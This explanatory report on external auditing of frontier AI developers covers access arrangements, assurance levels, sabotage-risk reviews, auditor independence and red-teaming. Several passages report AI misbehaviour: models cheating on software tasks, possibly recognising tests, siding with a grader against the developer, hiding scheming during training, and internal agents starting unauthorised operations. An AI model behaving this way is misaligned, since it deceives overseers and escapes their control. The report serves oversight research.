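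Most white-box tests, however, do not require the tester to have a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues suggest an API through which auditors run their own programs on the developer's machines and receive only the results. Auditors could first build their tests on a mock model they can fully access. The API would be hard to design, because some innocuous-looking results would let a user reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore call for a procedure for developers to object to particular requests and get a ruling. Where remote tools are too limited, auditors can work in a secure room at the company, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites.

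Trade secrets are harder to contain, since an evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Confidentiality agreements help, as does showing each person only what their task requires. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be the greater danger, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, adds that an outsider may be unable to repeat a company's test exactly if it depends on confidential techniques or on infrastructure that the company cannot securely share. Working on site would partly solve this problem.

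Some findings are dangerous in themselves, such as a working method for bypassing a model's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues suggest tiered clearance, in which only part of an audit team sees the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could summarise anything too sensitive for even those auditors to see.

The published report then needs redactions, which a company might also use to hide something embarrassing. A good redaction rule would list the permitted reasons for removing text and let the evaluator tell readers where the company had removed it. Apollo Research negotiated a related right with OpenAI, to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

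These precautions take up staff time, often when the same people are busy preparing a launch. Charnock and colleagues recommend using standard terms, so that the two sides don't have to negotiate each time, and having one staff member coordinate the visit. Both would save time, but somebody would still have to build the secure environment and supervise its use.

### A worked access arrangement

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) matches each kind of access to its risks and to precautions against them. They wrote it for a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after consulting 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators and elsewhere. Google supported the project. The risk ratings are the experts' judgements, and some of the threats are hypothetical. LLaMA is the report's only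 real case of a model leaking after its developer gave it to outside researchers.

Suppose an evaluator wants to fine-tune an unreleased model, to see whether a little extra training restores its ability to help make a biological weapon. Changing a model's weights is the riskiest access in the RUSI scheme. It rates high for tampering, for bypassing safeguards, for use in a real attack, and for access that continues after it should have ended. The taskforce's precautions, applied to this case, would produce an arrangement like this:

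1. **Before the test**, the developer vets the evaluator's staff and checks the organisation's security. They sign a contract that defines the task, sets an end date and protects the evaluator from liability for good-faith research.
2. **During the test**, the evaluator fine-tunes the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no means of exporting the weights. Staff sign in with hardware security keys, their accounts open only the tools they need, and the system logs each session for review.
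3. **If the model proves dangerous**, the evaluator tells the developer within an agreed number of hours, and they coordinate what to disclose and when.
4. **Afterwards**, the accounts expire automatically, the evaluator destroys any remaining data, and the two sides check that no dormant account remains.

Automatic expiry matters because, according to Hurel and colleagues, stolen passwords and forgotten accounts are dangers at every level of access. They also warn that even black-box access is risky, since someone who asks a model enough questions can use the answers to train an imitation.

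The arrangement protects the developer better than it protects the evaluator's independence. The taskforce makes the developer responsible for all the technical controls, so the evaluator has to trust that the sandbox contains the right model. The session logs could also show the developer which weaknesses the evaluator is pursuing, giving it time to prepare a reply or patch only those weaknesses. The contract could reduce both problems by naming the exact model version to be tested and barring the launch team from seeing the logs.

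### Time, computing power and further questions

Even with full access to a system, an evaluator would learn little in two days. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 had about a week. In one to three weeks, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones to an unfamiliar model or repeat those that went wrong. During a longer evaluation, however, the developer may keep changing the model and release something quite different from what the evaluators saw.

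Rare failures require a large computing budget. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it happen at least once in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A tester who runs a model 100 times has only a 9.5% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs, and needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance. If each run is a one-hour task for an AI agent, 3,000 runs would take 125 days one at a time, or 30 hours with 100 running at once. A limit on simultaneous runs could therefore make the test impractical, even if the contract permits it. Deeper access sometimes reduces the number of runs needed. When the failure consists of a single word, a tester who can see the model's probabilities can see the one-in-a-thousand chance directly.

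Evaluators also need the right to ask for more information, because their results raise questions that nobody could have listed in the contract. In 2025, OpenAI assured METR that its findings did not contradict the company's own. The assurance was useful, but to judge the quality of the company's tests, an evaluator has to see the methods and results behind it. In Apollo Research's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rate of deception might have meant that the model was honest or that it recognised the tests. Charnock and colleagues think that full reports and transcripts of a developer's internal tests could help to distinguish the two explanations.

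A fixed list of what evaluators may see can also go out of date. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models' visible reasoning now shows less of how they reach their answers. An agreement that mainly grants access to the raw chain of thought may therefore be less useful for the next model than for the last. It would be safer to base access rules on what the evaluator has to establish, such as why an agent took a harmful action. The evaluator could then call for activity logs, earlier versions of the model or its internal activations when the written reasoning is not enough.

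## What does an external audit of an AI developer involve?

With enough access, an auditor can test what a company says about itself. Suppose a developer claims that it checks whether every new model can help with biological weapons before its own staff start using it. The auditor first has to make the claim precise by asking which tests the company runs and whether "every new model" includes small experimental ones. The auditor also needs a standard for judging the tests, since a developer could keep its promise with one that is too easy. The field has no settled standard yet, so Brundage and colleagues would draw on the law, industry practice and the company's own policies, and have experts supply criteria for risks that those sources cover poorly.

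### From the claim to the report

The two sides then agree on the audit's scope, the auditor's access, and a way to settle disputes. In this example, the auditor might ask for a list of the year's training runs, the date of each biological test, and the date staff first used each model. A careful auditor picks models from the list at random, because the company, if left to choose, would probably offer its best-documented cases. The auditor then repeats some of the tests, checks that the tested version is the one in use, and interviews the people who ran the original tests. Deciding in advance which results would count as a failure makes it harder to explain away a bad one. If the company withholds something without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count that against it, as financial auditors may.

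The company sees a draft so that it can correct errors and supply missing evidence. It should not be able to negotiate the conclusion, and recording its objections and the auditor's replies helps prevent this. The final report states what the auditor examined, what the audit left out and why, how confident the auditor is, and what the company should fix. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the company's board the full report and the public a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair.

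An audit can go out of date within days if the developer gives the model a new tool or loosens a filter. Auditors should therefore state which model version and settings each finding depends on, and the finding should lapse when these change materially. Brundage and colleagues suggest re-examining things that change slowly, such as how the company makes safety decisions, once or twice a year. A training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger its own review, and software would monitor continuously for smaller changes. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be before a finding lapses. If the threshold is too low, companies' audits will keep expiring, and if it is too high, customers will rely on findings that no longer describe the system.

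### Why audit the company as well as the model?

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk:

- misuse, where someone deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, for example in a cyberattack;
- unintended behaviour, such as an agent permanently deleting important files;
- failures of information security, including theft of a model's weights or its users' data;
- harm that grows out of people's dealings with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement to self-harm.

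They focus on harms that can be linked directly to what a company did or failed to do, and leave out slower changes to society, such as people losing skills they hand over to machines.

An accurate report on one model can still mislead readers about these risks. The company may change the product's settings after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may do damage as part of an agent that takes many actions in sequence in other software. The company may also be careless with its internal models or its secrets. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen.

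Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to look at a company's hardware and decision-making as well as its software. Records of computing use, for example, might reveal a large training run that nobody had mentioned. This makes the audit much bigger, and they accept that it is hard to reach a confident conclusion about a whole company. A narrower audit is still useful if the report makes clear that it covers only one system.

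### Four levels of assurance

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much an auditor has checked and how much they have taken on trust. The costs are estimates by Brundage and colleagues, who describe them as highly uncertain.

| Level | What the auditor does | What the auditor still takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Tests several versions of one system over weeks or a few months, reads some internal documents and interviews key staff | Most of what the company says, including that its practice matches its documents and that it has no undisclosed models | $300,000 to $600,000 |
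| AAL-2, moderate | Spends months on one or more systems and on the company's practices, repeats a sample of its tests, and compares its decisions with its policies | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Works with the company for years, with white-box access, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring and hardware work as intended, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
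| AAL-4, very high | Sends in several independent teams, which inspect sites without warning, verify the hardware and watch continuously for deception | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat, and that well-studied cryptography has no unknown flaw | Several million dollars a year |

AAL-1 and AAL-2 can catch mistakes and sloppiness, but a company that tried to deceive its auditor would have a good chance of succeeding. AAL-3 should expose most concealment. AAL-4 is for those who assume the company will cheat if it can, such as a government checking whether a rival country's developers are keeping to an agreement. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 was very difficult at best and AAL-4 was infeasible, but suggested that if serious investment began soon,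 AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

Researchers have since made progress on some of the technology. An evaluator who tests a model through the company's API reveals the test questions to the company. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how AVERI, the auditing institute that Miles Brundage runs, avoided this in a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite that August. AVERI's questions and Google's weights went into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that runs code only after both sides have approved it, so neither side could read the other's data. The computer also produced evidence of which code it was running, a technique called hardware attestation that AAL-4 would need. But the model was small enough to fit on one chip, AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services signed the evidence.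 An enclave also cannot reveal a model that the company keeps outside it.

AAL-3 would also require auditors to follow training as it happens. In July 2026 Apollo Research proposed that outsiders examine intermediate versions of a model, its training data, and the developer's response to any warning signs. Apollo worries that a model might begin to scheme partway through training and learn to hide this before the final version. It has shown that intermediate versions can differ greatly. It took versions from different stages of one OpenAI training run and gave them extra training about what their grader and their developer wanted. In one scenario, MINT Research reports, an earlier version sided with the grader against the developer 40% of the time, and a later version did so 87% of the time. Yet when METR's team investigated the Hugging Face attack that summer, the scope it had agreed with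 OpenAI excluded how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 still looked out of reach in December 2026. No published assessment had combined years of continuous monitoring with authority to examine anything in the company. METR's review of four developers covered whole companies, but only for a single month. The audits promised under the White House accord are too new to provide evidence either way.

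### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

In 2025 Anthropic examined whether its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might, acting on their own, contribute to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that this risk was very low but not fully negligible. They considered nine routes to disaster, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. Their case rested mainly on three claims about Opus 4:

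1. It was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work.
2. It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks during complex tasks.
3. It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which Brundage and colleagues count among the first AAL-1 audits, took almost ten weeks. A small METR team read the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and samples of data from the company's tests of the models' behavior. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, for example that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform in tests. To check Anthropic's answers, METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen them, but it had interviewed only one by the time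 of publication. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's.

In one of its answers, Anthropic said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure is a problem because a model penalized for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR would have struggled to detect the pressure by testing the finished model, because a model trained this way might look well behaved.

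METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. It accepted the claim about complex tasks but only "mostly" agreed with the other two. METR thought Opus 4 might reason its way towards a harmful act by something like instinct, with nothing suspicious in its chain of thought. It also thought the model might recognise when it was being tested and behave better, which would weaken Anthropic's evidence that the model's goals were safe. METR complained that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues. Three remained in the final version, and METR thought none of them serious enough to change the conclusion.

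METR still had to take much on trust, as the definition of AAL-1 would suggest. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, and it relied on Anthropic's word that no employee had reported a breach of the company's safety framework involving sabotage. METR was able to tell readers that the redactions were reasonable and that the public report marked each one. Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication, under a confidentiality agreement, and made no changes.

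### Did later reviews go further?

METR's next review took three weeks and was more critical. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) dealt with Claude Opus 4.6, which cheated in more than 10% of its attempts at one set of long software tasks. Anthropic claimed the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests, and METR marked its view of that claim as "Uncertain". METR was also unimpressed by a staff survey that Anthropic used as evidence of the model's limits. According to Anthropic, none of 16 employees believed the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had at first said this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after the company followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them.

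METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. In May, METR (2026) relied even more on outside evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR accepted the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and said it would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR's *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section* (2026) considered Anthropic's changes and still found the support inadequate. METR's agreement each time doesn't show how much its reasons changed.

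The reviews became harsher, but METR was still mostly reviewing an argument that Anthropic had written, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the Opus 4.6 review. METR's assessment of the four developers went further, since METR chose the question and could publish without approval. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations, but could not have made them very hard to stop. But outside review had not become routine even at Anthropic. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the company's August 2026 report but had not.

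### Checking a company against its own rules

A third-party compliance review checks only whether the developer is following its own safety framework. Suppose the framework requires extra safeguards on any model that scores above a set threshold on a test of biological knowledge. The reviewer checks whether the company ran the test when required, whether the model exceeded the threshold, and whether the safeguards were working before release. This is easier than judging how dangerous the model is, because the company has already written down what it must do. An AAL-2 audit could include such a review. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require large developers to commission independent compliance audits.

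The weakness of auditing a developer against its own policies is that the developer wrote the standard. A developer with strict rules may fail on a detail while one with vague rules passes easily, so comparing their results could reward the less careful company. The policies may also leave out whole areas of risk. Brundage and colleagues examined policies from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, and judged that the policies fully covered only one of the four risk categories, information security. A reviewer who kept strictly to such policies would have little to say about risks such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

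Even a correct finding of compliance can be too reassuring. In *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, outside reviewers agreed with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.1 probably fell below one of the company's thresholds for chemical and biological risk, but warned that this level of testing would probably be too shallow for more powerful models. A compliance review is more useful if it comments on the quality of the tests as well as the result, as this one did. Reviewers can also compare the framework with the law and with what other developers do, although existing laws often require a company to have a safety policy without specifying much of its content.

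The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, says that outside assessments complement a developer's internal ones and do not replace them. Its members have an interest in keeping their own tests central, but METR's first review supports the point. METR knew what to ask about the chain of thought, and Anthropic had the records and staff to find the answer. Brundage and colleagues likewise see auditing as an addition to internal safety work, but they don't consider a company's own audit department independent enough to give the public credible assurance.

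### Can audits avoid becoming box-ticking?

Sceptics worry that audits will become a paperwork exercise. Once a company knows which measures count, it can improve those and neglect everything else, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. Official standards can take years to update, while AI changes within months, so auditors may check for outdated risks. Financial auditors have likewise sometimes followed every procedure and still missed problems that ran through the whole company.

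METR's checklist gives the sceptics some support. One of Anthropic's answers gave a mistaken assurance about the chain of thought, and METR found the mistake only because it asked what the answer was based on and had time to wait for a reply. One case cannot show how often follow-up questions will work, but it suggests that a checklist is more useful for starting an audit than for completing it.

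Brundage and colleagues propose to fix the goals of an audit and leave the methods flexible. Auditors would choose their own tests, keep the questions secret from the company, and widen the scope if they found something unexpected. They would also let skilled people attack the system without a script, since a standard test can only find the kinds of failure its designers thought of. If auditors had too much freedom, companies could shop around for a lenient one. A supervisory body could limit this by inspecting auditors' work, and could occasionally have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access to check the conclusion.

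## Can an auditor be independent of the company it audits?

A company that chooses its own auditor can look for a lenient one, and an auditor that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Even an auditor that has no owners in common with the company may still depend on it for income, information or future jobs for the auditor's staff.

### How a company can influence its auditor

Money is the most familiar influence on an auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit-rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

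An auditor may earn more from a company for other work than for the audit itself. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, also earned millions of dollars from Enron as a consultant. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) argues that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it didn't want to upset a valuable client.

An auditor that refuses all payment still needs the company to give it access. METR reviewed four developers in early 2026. Partly to keep good relations with them, it set a relatively high bar for contesting their redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between them on capabilities or safety, though a customer or legislator would have found those comparisons useful.

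A developer can also steer an honest auditor away from the main danger by leaving its internal models out of the contract. If the developer has the right to approve publication, it can influence the report too. It may never have to use that right, because an auditor who expects an objection may leave out the awkward sentence.

People also move between developers and evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie point out that an evaluator who used to work for a developer may still hold shares in it that they cannot yet sell. Another evaluator may hope to get a job there. In an extreme case of this conflict of interest, the American aviation regulator delegated some of the Boeing 737 MAX's certification to Boeing's own employees. An AI auditor who relies on a developer's staff to run the tests has a similar problem.

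### An experiment with polluting factories

The best evidence on whether different incentives produce more honest audits comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, many of its most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in its wastewater and smoke, and reports to the state regulator.

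The regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable, even though the rules were strict. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, but plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

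Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year trial with the regulator, covering 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery put 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. The auditor's fee came from a central pool. It was 45,000 rupees in the first year, whatever the report said.
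3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges took readings at plants in both groups. Under the old rules, auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke, with most of those readings just below it. The back-checks showed that 59% of the plants exceeded the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new rules cut that share to around 5%.

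Some audit firms worked for plants in both groups. These firms reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so better reporting didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

The plants also polluted less under the new rules. About six months after the last audit visit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. Several exceptionally dirty plants in the comparison group also enlarged the difference. It falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the most extreme readings are capped, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine. The plants had an incentive to clean up because the regulator acted on violations. In the year before the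 trial, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them.

The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so they could not measure how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They also think the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. If plants chose their own auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work.

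### Would the same changes work for AI?

Random assignment would be the hardest part to copy. Gujarat's trial drew on 42 audit firms in its first year, and they all measured the same pollutants in the same way. AI has fewer evaluators, and many of them specialise. Apollo Research looks for scheming, while SecureBio tests whether models could help someone cause a biological disaster. A lottery to choose a biology auditor might have only two or three entrants. An independent body could instead pick the most suitable evaluator, which would still stop the developer from choosing its own auditor.

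An auditor with few clients depends more on each one. A Gujarat audit team could take up to 15 plants a year, so a fully booked team that offended one plant risked losing a fifteenth of its work. An evaluator that examines four AI developers could lose a quarter of its access by offending one. Gujarat also legally required plants to submit audits, although about 30% of those in the trial filed none in a given year. A developer in a voluntary scheme can withdraw if it dislikes its assigned auditor. Assigning auditors would therefore work best if the law required developers to take part.

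Payment from a central pool is easier to transfer to AI, if the fee covers the work. Back-checks would suit some AI tests, because a second team could rerun a random sample of the first auditor's tests if the developer kept the exact version of the model. The colleges that did the back-checks in Gujarat never audited the plants in the trial, so they had no clients among them to protect. Government testers might do the back-checks for AI, but they too need the developer's permission where testing is voluntary.

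Paying auditors for accuracy requires a right answer to check their reports against. A back-check can show that a plant's smoke contained more particulates than the auditor reported, but no second measurement can verify a judgement such as "the risk of catastrophe is very low". Duflo and colleagues mention a possible substitute from economic theory, in which whoever commissions the work secretly changes something to see whether the agent reports it. A supervisor could likewise reward auditors for finding flaws planted in a model. The developer would have to help create the flawed model without warning the auditor, and an auditor who is good at finding planted flaws may still not be candid about real ones.

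### The terms that evaluators work under

METR accepts free computing from AI companies but no payment. Donations provide most of its funding, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. According to its *Updates* page, METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so a developer would find it hard to threaten its survival.

A developer could still shut METR out. Anthropic has not done so, even though METR criticised the company's evidence in two reviews that spring. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. This is encouraging, but the public seldom hears when a company decides not to invite an evaluator, so this one case cannot show how often criticism leads companies to deny access.

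Donors can also introduce bias. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators had been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many of its supporters fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. Money from such donors might tempt an evaluator to exaggerate a danger, whereas money from a developer would tempt it to play the danger down. Having both kinds of tie doesn't make an evaluator neutral, because the two pressures may affect different findings.

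OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company offers to pay every outside assessor, either directly or by subsidising their use of its models, and that some decline. The payment never depends on the results. But assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, to protect secrets and check facts.

The sample contract terms that OpenAI released with this explanation give the company considerable control. They make confidential the outputs of an unreleased model, any work the assessor produces by using it, and the terms of the agreement itself. An assessor who found a serious flaw before release would need OpenAI's written approval to publish it, and might also need permission to describe the clause that required this. An agreement in November 2026 improved on the last point by giving Apollo Research the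 right to explain the conditions of its work. OpenAI's protocols for that month's embedded assessors also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which are set intervals between working for a company and assessing it, in either order.

Evaluators have begun to write common rules. Transluce's *Governance* page describes the AI Evaluator Forum as a network that Transluce founded and chairs. In December 2025 the Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. Its open letter of September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), went further on several points:

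- Developers should not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on their findings.
- Evaluators should have full editorial control. Developers may request redactions only for a limited time and for reasons such as security, privacy or intellectual property.
- Evaluators need protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding they can count on after an unflattering report.

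The condition about other business would have applied to Arthur Andersen. It may soon matter in AI, because Anthropic has named Accenture, a large consulting firm, as one of its evaluators. Readers of Accenture's findings will want to know what other business the two companies do together.

SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, shows how an evaluator can apply it while accepting some money from those it assesses. It asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment, takes nothing from others, and tells readers which arrangement applied. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information, but not bad results. It also publishes its own report or statement where it can, so that a company cannot present SecureBio's findings out of context.

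AEF-1 still has gaps. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that its employment question covers only people who work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation, which leaves out recent jobs and pending offers. Citing METR's own disclosures, Bak-Coleman says that one evaluator on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, yet METR could correctly answer "No" to the employment question. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months.

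Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 bars the developer under assessment from controlling the assessor but does not expressly bar the developer's rivals from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not automatically disqualify Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. Nothing public indicates that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Still, a harsh report on OpenAI could benefit Anthropic, so it is odd for a standard of independence to require only disclosure of a rival's investment.

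An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), argued that the Forum's twelve member organisations share many funders, that some people sit on more than one of their boards, and that some of their leaders came from AI companies. These ties make it harder for the members to check one another, though they don't prove that any report was wrong. The members also wrote the rules they promise to follow.

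### What each remedy would cost

| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves in place | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | No single developer controls an auditor's fee | Developers' control of access; job offers | A new body to run, and a risk that it always funds the same kind of auditor |
| Assignment by a third party | The developer cannot shop for leniency | Influence over scope and publication | Time lost while each new auditor learns how the company works |
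| Cooling-off periods | Staff cannot move straight between a developer and its auditor | Friendships, habits of thought and fees | Fewer experienced people to do the work |
| Disclosure | Readers learn about the conflict | The conflict itself | Little money, but readers must guess how far to discount the report |
| Liability | Careless or dishonest reports become expensive | Bias that nobody can prove in court | Insurance, vaguer conclusions and the loss of small evaluators |
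| Supervisor of auditors | Somebody checks the auditors and can bar bad ones | The developer's choice and payment of its auditor, unless other rules change them | Fees or taxes, and scarce experts |

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each leading developer pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund, or roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would choose and pay the assessors. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, would start the fund and provide the first money, which would be quick but would give the companies a say in the fund's design. A compulsory levy would prevent a developer from cutting its contribution after a bad report, but it would need legislation.

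They would also rotate assessors who work with only one company. Gujarat's three-year limit suggests that rotation achieves little by itself, because a plant that had to change auditors could pick another lenient one. Rotation would be more useful if someone else chose the replacement, but a new auditor might take months to understand a developer's systems.

Excluding everyone with industry ties would remove many of the people who know where to look for problems, since someone who has built a developer's tests is likely to know their weak points. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for moves between developers and auditors in both directions, but two years is a long wait in a field where technical knowledge goes out of date within months. Evaluators who must give up a future job at a developer may also want higher pay.

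According to Bak-Coleman, the two main professional bodies for American heart specialists let experts with ties to a relevant company help discuss medical guidelines, but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. An AI auditor could similarly have a former employee of the audited company explain how it trains its models, while colleagues without such ties decide what to conclude. This seems better than excluding such people entirely, provided that the auditor has enough staff without ties to challenge their account.

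Liability is harder to get right. An auditor who could be sued for a negligent report would have reason to check more thoroughly, but might also refuse to give any overall view of a risk that nobody can measure well. A large consulting firm could survive a lawsuit that would close a small nonprofit. Brundage and colleagues favour legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practice, while ensuring that someone is still responsible for harm.

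Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit to supervise AI auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after Enron's collapse. The PCAOB decides who may audit American public companies, investigates auditors and can fine them. The AI nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards.

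Companies continued to pay their auditors after the PCAOB was created. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission called for mandatory auditor rotation, but lawmakers did not adopt it. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. A body modeled on the PCAOB would therefore provide something like Gujarat's back-checks, but not its independent assignment and payment of auditors.

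The small number of AI auditors would weaken a supervisor too. If only two organisations could do a rigorous biology audit, barring one would give the other a monopoly, so the supervisor might hesitate to use its most serious penalty. It would also compete with auditors and developers for the same experts. And it would need the power to demand records from developers as well as auditors, because crucial evidence that a developer had withheld from its auditor would not be in the auditor's files.

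## What do red teams and outside researchers find, and what do they miss?

Red teams do not need the settled standard that auditors lack, because making an AI system do something it should not do even once proves that it can. Finding nothing is harder to interpret, since the system may be safe or the team may have lacked the time or skill to break it.

### How an invited exercise runs

Ahmad and colleagues explain that OpenAI's own staff first decide what to test, because they have seen the early results and know which abilities to expect. For each area, the staff write down who might harm whom and how, then use this to choose which experts to invite. For GPT-4, the company wanted people who knew about natural science, hacking, and models that act on their own or seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, people with experience of misinformation and bias were more useful. The experts can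 then add dangers that the staff had not thought of.

The company also has to choose which version of the model to have tested. Testing an early version without safeguards leaves time to plan protections, but that version may be awkward to use, and later changes may make the findings obsolete. With a more finished version, testers can attack the safeguards. Only the released product has all of them, including account monitoring, but by then the public is using it too.

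OpenAI gives testers a description of the model, its known weaknesses and its safeguards. If it wants to discover unfamiliar risks, it lets them explore freely. If it already has a particular attack in mind, it tells them what to try and how to present the results. For each finding, the testers record their request, the model's reply, a category, a severity rating and their reasons for the rating.

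OpenAI then compares the findings with its policies and sometimes discovers that no policy covers them. Testers found that GPT-4o, a model that can talk, had imitated the user's voice without being asked, which could help a fraudster. OpenAI added safeguards and a test that detects when the model departs from its approved voice.

A company can turn a good finding into a test that it runs again on later versions. Testers exploring DALL-E 3 found gaps in its handling of misleading pictures, sexual images and self-harm. OpenAI used their prompts as seeds, had GPT-4 write many more of the same kind, and used a GPT-4 classifier to check that the system refused or safely reworded each one. Such a test is cheap and quick to repeat, but it covers only flaws similar to those people have already found. In this case GPT-4 also both wrote the prompts and checked the responses, so a blind spot in the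 model could have affected both steps.

Human red teamers cost more than software, and the work can hurt them. They have to think like attackers and read harmful material for long periods, so Ahmad and colleagues recommend fair pay, mental-health support and informed consent. The researchers also expect a shortage of suitable people, since judging whether an expert-level answer is dangerous takes an expert.

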